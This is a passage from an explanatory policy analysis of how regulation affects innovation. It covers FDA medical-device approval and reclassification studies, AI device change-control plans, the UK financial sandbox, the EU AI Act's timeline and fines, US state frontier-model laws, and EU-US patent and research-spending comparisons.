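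Firms can normally test unapproved devices on patients only in formal studies, with the patients' informed consent and a review by an ethics board. A device maker therefore can't run A/B tests on its customers as freely as an online firm can.

### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later ones. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. By contrast, earlier research on drugs had found an advantage for the first product.

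Stern roughly estimates that the extra wait costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on a draft of the paper, puts the cost of the wait at $6.7 million and the total at $94 million. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the wait also equals 16% to 21% of the time a first device can expect to be the only one on the market, which implies that this time without competitors lasts roughly three to four years.

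Small firms were less likely to go first. Private companies with revenue below $500 million made 7% of the first devices and 14% of the later ones, Fierce Biotech reported. This fits the theory that delay hurts firms most when they are short of cash, but small firms may also avoid going first for other reasons, such as the expense of persuading doctors to use an unfamiliar product.

Many of the longest delays affected devices that used technology the FDA already knew but belonged to a new product category. How new the technology was had little to do with the extra wait. The FDA was unsure how to judge studies of devices in a new category, and the makers were unsure which data to collect. MedWrench's *Two eminent reasons to speed device approvals* describes Stern's example of drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine. The first maker applied in 2002, but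 the FDA did not publish its criteria until 2008, after it had received five applications and cleared four.

Stern also looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA published formal guidance. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that reduction may have come from the FDA's growing experience with the devices. Still, the finding is some of the best evidence for von Grafenstein's view that clearer guidance can help firms even if the rule stays just as strict.

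European evidence on approval delays is more limited. A patent runs from the day a firm files it, so time spent in review shortens the period of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13%. The 13% figure is calculated from assumptions, and most earlier evidence came from firms' own reports.

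### Moving a device to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class when it decides that it understands the device well enough. These decisions are hard to predict. For example, the FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, finishing in 1994. Because firms had little chance to time their research around these moves, the moves are useful as natural experiments.

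Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare the reclassified devices with similar ones that stayed in their class. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change. Only 12 kinds of device moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, while dozens moved from Class II to Class I.

| Change relative to similar devices | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
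|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up by 140% to over 300% | Up 62%, but not significant in the main comparison |
| Citations per patent | Two to three times as many | Up 87%, but not significant in the main comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% in patent records |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | No clear change, possibly a rise | Down 61–71% |

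The largest percentage increases start from very small numbers. Before the move to Class II, a typical device type attracted one new firm every ten years, so a 600% increase means about seven per decade. The estimates have also changed between drafts. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) put the increase in new manufacturers at 1,000%. The estimated fall in prices depends on which medical procedures count as using a device. Rogers used a language model to match procedures to devices, and the estimated fall shrinks to about 13% when human coders do the matching.

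The increase in patents is more convincing evidence of new research than the increase in FDA applications. Applications jumped immediately, partly because firms could now sell products they had already developed or were selling in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, as they should if firms had started new projects.

Firms with little FDA experience gained the most after devices moved to Class II. The least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more new products, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced. The smallest firms also had the largest increases in patents. Approval costs had evidently kept out inventors who had workable ideas but lacked money or regulatory know-how.

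The safety results for the two moves differ. Devices that moved to Class II had no significant change in serious incidents, but the sample of 12 kinds of device is too small to rule out a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the results in an earlier draft as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

Devices that moved to Class I became safer, and Rogers attributes this mainly to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected many manufacturers from being sued over injuries, and they lost this protection when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. It did not improve after a 2015 reclassification of devices whose makers had no such protection to lose. The finding therefore supports replacing review with the threat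 of lawsuits for simple products, but gives little support to removing review where injured people would struggle to sue.

The effect of a lighter rule on safety also depends on the age of the technology. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II makes serious incidents a larger share of reported incidents if the device has been in use for less than about 30 years, and a smaller share if it is older. For a move to Class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. Both cutoffs are approximate because they come from a straight line fitted through scattered results. The increase in patents after a move to Class II was also largest for younger devices, so the devices that would gain the most innovation from a lighter rule are also those for which it adds the most risk. Medical products built on large language models are only a few years old and fall into this group.

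Grennan and Town reached a more favourable view of approval in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compared device rules in the United States and the EU. They estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best level, and that requiring more testing before sale would raise economic benefit in the EU by 20%. Without the information from required tests, buyers in their model would find new devices too risky, and the market would shut down. Rogers notes that their study covered high-risk heart devices, so the two sets of findings are compatible, since review can be worth its cost for a new heart device but waste money on a device that doctors have used for decades.

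### Software that keeps changing

Approval is more complicated for AI than for contact lenses because developers can improve AI every few weeks by training it on new data. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with AI by June 2026, and that makers generally lock the software after authorisation.

Suppose the dental-software firm sells a Class II program that finds cavities in X-rays. If it made three improved versions and each review caused the average delay of ten months, the firm would spend 30 months waiting. Dentists would use an outdated version in the meantime.

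Congress dealt with this by allowing predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with its original application and can later make the changes described in it without applying again. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the maker lists the changes in the plan, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The plan does not allow software to keep learning on its own and does not cover new medical uses. The dental firm could retrain its program on more X-rays but would have to apply again before using it to look for gum disease.

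*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training and check that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. They could then release it without a new application.

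Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 devices with AI that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. Use is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025, after publishing its final guidance in December 2024.

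The study that produced the 5.4% figure could not identify what was holding makers back. One likely reason is that a maker has to predict its changes when it first applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that developers of innovative AI often can't do this. A firm might plan to retrain its model on more scans, for example, but could hardly describe a type of model that nobody has invented yet. Some makers may also have no updates planned. The counts cover approved plans, so they don't show how many updates firms have released under those plans.

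The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes defined in the first assessment do not require a second one. But the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, so a cautious firm may seek a second assessment anyway.

### Selling first and collecting evidence afterwards

In 2026 the FDA began a pilot that goes much further than change control plans. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected American makers can supply digital devices to patients before authorisation if the devices pose no serious risk and doctors use them within a particular government payment scheme for chronic disease. The FDA may also waive its usual requirements for studies of unapproved devices. In return, the makers collect data on how patients fare and report it to the FDA, which expects them to apply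 for authorisation later.

The FDA plans to accept up to about ten device makers into its TEMPO pilot in each of four medical areas. In July 2026 it announced the first, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, whose programme helps people manage or detect early diabetes. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether selected devices work for these uses. Yesil Science's blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that there were four participants by early September, and that critics complain the companies largely define their own safety limits.

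The pilot may help finished products reach patients sooner, but it does little for early experiments. The FDA says a device that is not fully built is unlikely to be a good candidate.

### The British financial sandbox

The best evidence on supervised testing comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms, and more than 50 countries have since copied the idea. A firm tries its product on a limited number of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA. A case officer helps the firm design the test and understand the rules. Afterwards, the firm submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation.

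Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of firms to enter the FCA's sandbox, between 2016 and 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. It looked for genuine innovations that would benefit consumers, so the accepted firms were probably better than average before they entered. A simple comparison with other start-ups would therefore overstate the sandbox's effect.

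To reduce this problem, the economists compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would later pass the same selection and enter. Their main sample had 56 firms. In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money from investors, and entering the sandbox increased that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The amount raised increased by about 15%, or $700,000.

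The 15% estimate is less reliable than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the estimate depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. If firms raise money 50% more often and the size of a typical deal stays the same, they raise about 50% more, not 15%. Cornelli and colleagues report that their results hold under other ways of handling the zeros, so the evidence that funding rose is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

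The increase was larger for small and young firms, and came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. It was smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests the sandbox helped by reassuring investors who knew little about a firm and by advising managers who knew little about the rules. But investors may also have seen acceptance as the FCA's endorsement of a firm, in which case the FCA's choice of firms mattered more than the tests.

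Selection is a more serious problem for the survival results. About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms that had never entered. The economists matched the two groups on age, location, industry and a few other characteristics but could not match them on the quality of their ideas, which is what the FCA looked for. Sandbox firms also obtained more patents after entry, although few firms had any. Timing could also distort the funding results if firms put off raising money until the FCA had accepted them.

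A better test would compare firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected. The FCA doesn't publish the names of firms it rejects, so outside researchers can't make this comparison. A regulator could also choose by lottery among applicants that meet its standard.

### Forbidding a test or setting its terms

Suppose the dental-software firm has ten ideas for its X-ray program, and only one will work well. If it needs a €20 million approval before patients can use any of them, it has to guess which idea is best and pay for that approval. If it can instead test each idea on consenting patients under supervision for €50,000, it spends €500,000 testing all ten and seeks approval only for the one that works best. The final product must meet the same standard either way. In the earlier cost-per-test model, allowing supervised testing removes most of the extra charge on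 each test.

The AI Act is closer to the second kind of rule. It exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk uses such as hiring, a firm can run such a test outside a sandbox if the national authority approves its plan. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Participants must normally consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

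The Act also requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. As adopted in 2024, it set a deadline of August 2026. A participating firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. In the UK that year, the medicines regulator admitted seven medical products to the second round of its AI Airlock scheme, and the FCA began a separate scheme for testing AI with live customers.

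These groups are much smaller than the 56 firms in the British funding study, so any effect on research would be hard to detect. The number of participants also doesn't show whether they ran tests they would otherwise have dropped. Sandboxes are hard to expand because each firm needs attention from officials who understand its product. A rule that lets any firm run a test on published terms could reach far more firms.

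Supervised testing, like Gans's learning by doing, works best when harm appears quickly and the firm can undo it. If the dental firm's program wrongly predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the receptionist can correct the mistake the same day. But a six-month trial may end before anyone notices that a cancer-screening program has missed a tumour.

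## What the first studies of AI rules show

The main duties under the AI Act and American state laws on frontier models (the most capable AI models) have only just taken effect or are still a year or more away. The first studies therefore mostly measure how firms react to the prospect of a rule, which can differ from how they act once they must comply.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

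In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The later dates in the table come from the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the earlier ones come from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
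| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent; marking duty for generative systems released before August 2026 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
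| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in products that already fall under safety rules, such as medical devices |

General-purpose models can serve many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Under the EU AI Act, their developers must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the last two duties apply to most free, open-source models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations have extra duties. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, cites a count of 12 developers that have probably exceeded that threshold, seven of them American and one European.

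According to the amendment, delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the burden "heavier than expected". Under the amended rules, AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, a category that can make a system high-risk. More firms may also use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in their systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. This criticism is largely fair for hiring software, whose main duties stay the same and start 16 months later, but less so for a company whose AI only makes a lift run more efficiently, since it may now escape all the high-risk duties.

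Another provision could distort later research on the Act. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 regardless. Firms therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. A researcher who counted launches might see a boom in 2027 and a slump in 2028, even though firms had only moved their release dates. The loss would come from improvements that firms no longer made, which are much harder to count.

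### State laws and the plans to override them

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and applies from January 2027.

RAISE imposes much the same duties as SB 53, including reporting serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours to report, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, an American policy institute. Lawmakers removed mandatory outside audits from both bills before they became law, but a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 includes them.

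CSIS finds that the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirror what the industry already does. The extra cost for a large developer is therefore probably small and would be hard for a study to detect. Comparing states would not help, because a developer usually sells the same model across the country, so an audit required by Illinois would affect its work in Texas as well.

The state laws may not last. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against "burdensome" ones created a task force to challenge them and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Congress has considered going further. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft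 from September would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft is law, so developers still have to follow the state laws.

The pressure may have discouraged some states. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025 (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The number of laws fell by a much smaller percentage, from 121 to 109.

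The federal government has restricted or delayed some advanced models on national-security grounds. In June 2026, for example, it ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to non-US citizens. Anyone attributing a late release in 2026 to SB 53 would first have to rule out such federal action.

### Health-care devices and new companies

The earliest studies of the AI Act look for a change after its announcement. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examines six years of data on approvals of health-care devices that use AI, patent filings for such products, and venture funding for young health-care AI companies. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and then checks whether the figures jump or change direction. For instance, if approvals were rising by two a month before the event and kept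 rising by two a month afterward, the event had no visible effect.

They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in OECD data. That gap may have existed before the announcement, so it is weak evidence that the Act did harm.

Finding no effect is also limited evidence that the rules are harmless. A device approved in 2022 reflects work begun years earlier, and patents also appear late, so six years of data can easily miss a modest change. Device makers are also used to regulators, so extra paperwork may burden them less than it would a software company that has never needed approval.

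The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Approvals of AI devices did not drop, which suggests that the two laws together did not quickly drive out many of them, although rapid progress in AI could have hidden some of the damage.

Founders can react to a draft law faster than device makers can, so reactions before a law takes effect are easier to detect among new companies. Crunchbase, one of the databases used in the GDPR venture studies, lists more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States. This relative decline appears in several versions of the difference-in-differences calculation. In the same data, the GDPR appears to have had only a slight and temporary effect.

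But the American AI boom, which also complicates the GDPR studies, makes the United States a poor comparison, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Europe would have fallen behind even without the draft Act. Crunchbase adds many companies only when they raise money, so young firms may be missing from the last years of the data, especially in countries where funding takes longer. More American founders may also have started calling ordinary software AI once investors were paying extra for AI.

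The timing could help separate these explanations. If the Act deterred founders, the gap should have opened in 2021, and if ChatGPT caused it, most of the gap should have opened in 2023. Researchers could also compare start-ups within Europe, because the proposed Act placed heavy duties on software for hiring or credit scoring and hardly any on software for video games. A larger fall among the first group would be much better evidence that the Act deterred founders than a gap between continents.

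### Managers who read about a possible law

The only controlled experiment on AI rules avoids the problem of finding a comparison group. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, recruited more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail. All of them read an introduction about the spread of AI. A control group read nothing more, and the others also read one of four texts:

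- A proposed federal law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, that would make large firms assess their own AI systems.
- The plans of the regulator for the manager's own industry, such as the FDA for health care.
- A reminder that existing law on injuries, employment and civil rights already covers AI.
- California's consumer privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the next year and divided a hypothetical AI budget between six kinds of spending. Because the texts were assigned at random, differences between the groups should come from the texts.

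On average, managers planned to use AI in about 3.4 processes. Those who read about the proposed federal law planned about 16% fewer, or roughly half a process. The texts about industry regulators had a smaller effect. Managers who read any of the texts about regulation also attached more importance to the safety of AI.

The effect on research is less clear. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that managers gave 22% of the budget to research and development and 15% to planning an AI strategy. Most of the texts raised the share for strategy by two to three percentage points, mainly by reducing the shares for staff training and software from outside suppliers. But the managers allocated percentages, not amounts of money, so research spending could still fall if the whole budget shrank. A firm that cut a €100,000 AI budget by 16% and kept the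 research share at 22% would spend about €18,500 on research instead of €22,000.

After reading about regulation, health care managers planned to file more patents and retail managers planned to file fewer. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because patents are central to health care and matter less to retailers. But with four texts, three industries and many questions, a few such differences will appear by chance.

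Small firms, with revenue below $10 million, cut their plans most. Yet the proposed federal law would have covered only firms with annual receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most of the small firms would have been exempt. This fits the idea that a law can deter firms it doesn't cover, though their managers may also have been thinking of other rules.

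Managers who read the reminder about existing law planned to adopt less AI, even though it announced no new duties or costs. At least some of the effect must therefore come from thinking about legal risk just before answering, and managers may have forgotten that risk by the time they set budgets.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also measures intentions, not behaviour. The managers worked at companies that use AI, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. Brookings notes in its summary that a rule could slow innovation at companies that buy AI while increasing it at companies that develop AI, for example by creating demand for safer products. Although the experiment is good evidence that talk of regulation makes managers more cautious, it is poor evidence about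 research at AI developers.

### Four million model descriptions

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied what developers on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, write about the Act. Each model, data set or demonstration on the site can have a card, a page where its owner describes it. They searched about 4.2 million cards, along with discussions and the notes that developers attach to changes. The search covered material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

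Two people read and classified every match by hand. Many were irrelevant because the search term "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. They found 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or 0.033% of the total. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance and responsibility, often a sentence or two asserting that a model complies or that its users must make sure they comply. Few explained how the owner had complied.

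Many of the models in the study are small variations on someone else's, and many of the owners live outside Europe or have no duties under the Act. Others may comply without naming it, so the low figure does not mean that 99.97% of developers ignore the law. The study also doesn't measure research, and it can't count models that developers decided not to share.

The developer of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew them partly to prepare for the EU AI Act. The Act therefore helped remove models that others could build on, though these were old versions and the developer also wanted a tidier product range. Another owner argued that the Act did not apply because its model had used fewer than 10^23 operations. The Act has no such threshold for general-purpose models; the number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance. If developers misread the rules in this way,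 some will do unnecessary work and others will skip work that the law requires.

### Why Italy's ChatGPT ban is a poor guide

Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Because the block came almost without warning and affected only one country, economists can compare Italian programmers' output and Italian share prices with those elsewhere in Europe to estimate its effects.

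Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT took a finished tool away from people who were using it. If Italian programmers wrote less code that month, or investors sold shares in companies that relied on ChatGPT, that would show how useful the tool was. A compliance duty, by contrast, usually leaves the tool available and puts the cost on its developer. The ban was also too short to change most research plans.

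OpenAI's work to end the ban was the closest thing to compliance. The company explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. Estimating the effect on research would require knowing how many engineers did this work and what other work they postponed.

### Safety work at the largest developers

Compliance staff are a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. In a hypothetical example, a developer with a research budget of $10 billion pays 50 people $400,000 a year each to deal with the AI Act and the state laws. That comes to $20 million, or 0.2% of the research budget. The team would have to be 25 times as large to reach 5%.

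Much of that research budget also pays for computing rather than people. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that at least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's 2026 accounts. Paperwork uses almost none of that computing power.

Figures on safety work are easier to find than figures on compliance, but they can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI that is much more capable than people. The promise did not cover computing power it secured later. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of today's total would be 5% of the total a year from now.

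Gan's model assumes that 5% of computing power initially goes to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers, so safety takes about 9% of research computing. Because these shares are assumed, they cannot show how developers actually divide their computing power.

Safety work and compliance partly overlap. A scientist looking for ways to stop models deceiving their users is doing safety research, whether or not the law requires it. A lawyer who summarises training data for the EU is complying with the law but is unlikely to make the model safer. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon can be both. If the developer would have run that test anyway, the law added only the cost of writing it up.

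Counting all safety work as a cost of regulation would therefore greatly exaggerate that cost. It would also treat safety research as a loss to research, although safety research produces new knowledge and companies record it in their accounts as research and development. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and Gan notes that it is hard for outsiders to tell safety research from capabilities research.

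A law that required more safety research could still slow progress in capability. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it receives. Suppose a rule raised safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 10%, and all of the increase came from capability research. Capability research's share would fall from 50% to 45%, and its pace would fall to √(45/50), or about 95%, of its previous level. If the developer took the computing power from customers instead, capability research would continue at the same pace, but customers would get a slower or more limited service. So even a strict rule about safety research might have little effect on the speed of other research. However, the estimated size of the slowdown depends on the square-root relationship, which is an assumption.

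### Fines on worldwide turnover

Nagrath, writing for the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the main threat to American research comes from the AI Act's fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Nagrath gives the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. Nagrath thinks such fines would leave American companies with less money for research and make them afraid to try new things. Chinese companies sell little AI in Europe and would face no comparable burden.

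The 7% ceiling applies only to banned practices, such as social scoring. For most other breaches, including breaches of the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, the ceiling is 3%. For Microsoft that is still about $8.5 billion, or 65% of the AI revenue in Nagrath's example. An AI-only company with $13 billion in revenue would face at most $390 million for the same breach. Nagrath is right that the rule exposes diversified companies to much larger fines.

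The usual reason for this design is deterrence. Microsoft takes in $390 million in about half a day, so a fine based on AI revenue alone might not change its behaviour. SB 53 takes the opposite approach and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about two minutes of Microsoft's revenue. Under the AI Act, most large companies face the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower. The 2026 amendment extended the lower amount to firms that have recently outgrown the medium-sized category.

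A company that complies pays no fine, so the maximum fine matters for research mainly when a company can't tell whether a new product is legal. Suppose Microsoft expected a new feature to earn $50 million in Europe and saw a 1% chance of a fine. If the fine were the maximum $8.5 billion, the expected fine would be $85 million, and it would make sense to drop the feature. Microsoft would go ahead if the fine were a tenth of that, because the expected fine would be only $8.5 million.

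Experience with the GDPR suggests that fines under the AI Act will stay well below the legal maximum. The largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's revenue, while the law allowed up to 4%. Regulators may apply the AI Act more strictly, but the GDPR is the closest precedent.

The comparison with China is the weakest part of the argument. The same fines apply to any Chinese company that sells AI in Europe. By Nagrath's own figures, American chatbots have more than 95% of European traffic and Chinese ones have 0.03%. American companies face most of the risk because they have most of the market, and the revenue from that market helps pay for their research.

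Nagrath's claim about fear of fines can be tested. If turnover-based fines discourage new products, diversified companies such as Microsoft should hold back more AI features from Europe than companies that sell little besides AI.

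## How much of the gap between Europe and the United States regulation explains

Studies of a single law can miss the combined effect of all the others, so public debate often compares whole economies. The EU has more digital rules than the United States and spends less on research and development. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) puts EU spending at an average of 2.22% of GDP from 2021 to 2023, compared with 3.55% in the United States. Many politicians and technology executives blame the rules for this gap.

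Europe and the United States also differ in their industries, investors, universities and languages, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that regulation is the cause. The GDPR and the AI Act cannot have created the gap in research intensity, meaning research spending as a share of GDP, because it was already 0.82 percentage points in 2005, 13 years before the GDPR applied. Bradford points out that no European equivalents emerged when Google started in 1998 or Facebook in 2004, although Europe's rules were much looser then. An EU law of 2000 protected online platforms from liability in much the same way as American law did. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whom Bradford disputes, argues that weak American privacy law gave Silicon Valley an advantage even in those years. The EU did have a milder data-protection law from 1995, which may have made some difference.

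A country can have strict rules and still spend heavily on research. According to Tomić and Dragičević, the EU regulates no more strictly than Japan or South Korea, and South Korea spends a larger share of its GDP on research than the United States does. American companies that sell in Europe must also obey EU law, and Bradford notes that the largest of them kept innovating. Compliance is harder for a European start-up, which must follow these laws from its first customer, while an American one can grow at home first.

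### Patents before and after three EU laws

The policy scholars Tomić and Dragičević tested the claim with 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They compared the average number of patents per year before and after the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a programme of climate laws and spending that the EU announced in 2019. For each comparison, they counted only patents in the area concerned.

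| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security and encryption, around the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Climate technology, around the Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| Batteries, around the Green Deal | 55.2% | 40.1% | 124.9% |
| Core AI methods, around the AI Act | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |

They conclude that none of the three reduced European innovation, because patents rose every time and the EU beat the United States on climate technology and AI. They also write that the EU did not lag behind other comparators, but the table shows that it trailed the rest of the world in every row.

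Showing that European patents did not fall is much weaker than showing that regulation had no effect, because patents, like venture funding, can grow and still fall behind those in the United States. If European privacy patents had grown as fast as American ones after the GDPR, there would have been about 20% more of them.

Tomić and Dragičević answer that the missing patents were mostly of low quality. They treat patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three as a proxy for inventions valuable enough to protect in several major markets. When they counted only these, European privacy patents grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%. However, this filter selects for collaboration across borders, so it counts a joint application by firms in Munich and Vienna but not one by firms in Boston and San Francisco. EU research grants usually require partners from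 several countries, so they could produce the European growth without any improvement in quality.

Patents on security and encryption are also a poor measure of what the GDPR might have harmed, because they include inventions that firms made to comply but not the apps that start-ups abandoned.

The AI comparison is weaker still, because its "after" period is only 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April of that year, so most of the 2021 patents came from research that began before anyone had seen a draft. Comparing one year with the average of the previous five also mainly measures how fast AI patenting was already growing.

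Subsidies complicate both of Europe's better results. The Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan, and the EU backed AI with research money and a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effects of the money from those of the rules because the two arrived so closely together. The GDPR had no such funding, so it is their cleanest test of regulation alone. It is also the only case in which the EU fell behind the United States in the full count.

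Another test used synthetic control, which compares the EU with a weighted mix of other countries. For the GDPR, a mix of 70% United States and 30% Japan had followed the EU closely before 2018, and the EU's figure for privacy patents then fell 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix. Repeating the test for each of the 11 comparison countries placed the EU's result third out of 12, a p-value of 0.25, which is not statistically significant. Even first place would have given 1 in 12, or about 0.08, so the test could never have reached the usual 0.05 level, and the lack of a significant result is very weak evidence that there was no loss. The result for AI was not significant either, and for climate technology no mix of countries resembled the EU well enough for a comparison.

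### The two percent figure

Tomić and Dragičević also estimated how much of the gap in research intensity is explained by regulation, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. In a decomposition, they estimated how research intensity varies with each of six factors, then multiplied each estimate by the difference in that factor between the EU and the United States. Suppose that each extra percentage point of high-tech industry goes with 0.04 points more research spending, and that the United States has 10 points more high-tech industry. Industry mix would then account for 0.4 points, or a third of a gap of 1.2 points.

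| Factor | Share of the gap explained | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 43% to 59% |
| Industry mix | 48% | 40% to 57% |
| Public research money | 34% | 26% to 42% |
| Venture capital | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Market integration | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Regulation | 1.7% | −4% to 10% |

The 1.7% is based on an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers items such as state ownership, licensing and barriers to entering industries like energy and transport. The index leaves out data protection and AI, so the 1.7% does not measure the effect of digital law. In the estimates, stricter regulation goes with very slightly more research, yet regulation still accounts for a positive share of the American lead. In a standard decomposition, that can happen only if the index rates the United States as more heavily regulated than the EU, which suggests that it does not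 capture the rules that critics of the GDPR object to.

The larger shares add up to 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors, so they are not separate parts of a whole. Public research money is part of total research spending, so it explains the total partly by definition. Regulation may also affect industry mix and venture capital. If the GDPR drove away some American investors, as the venture studies suggest, part of the 12% attributed to venture capital is an effect of the law.

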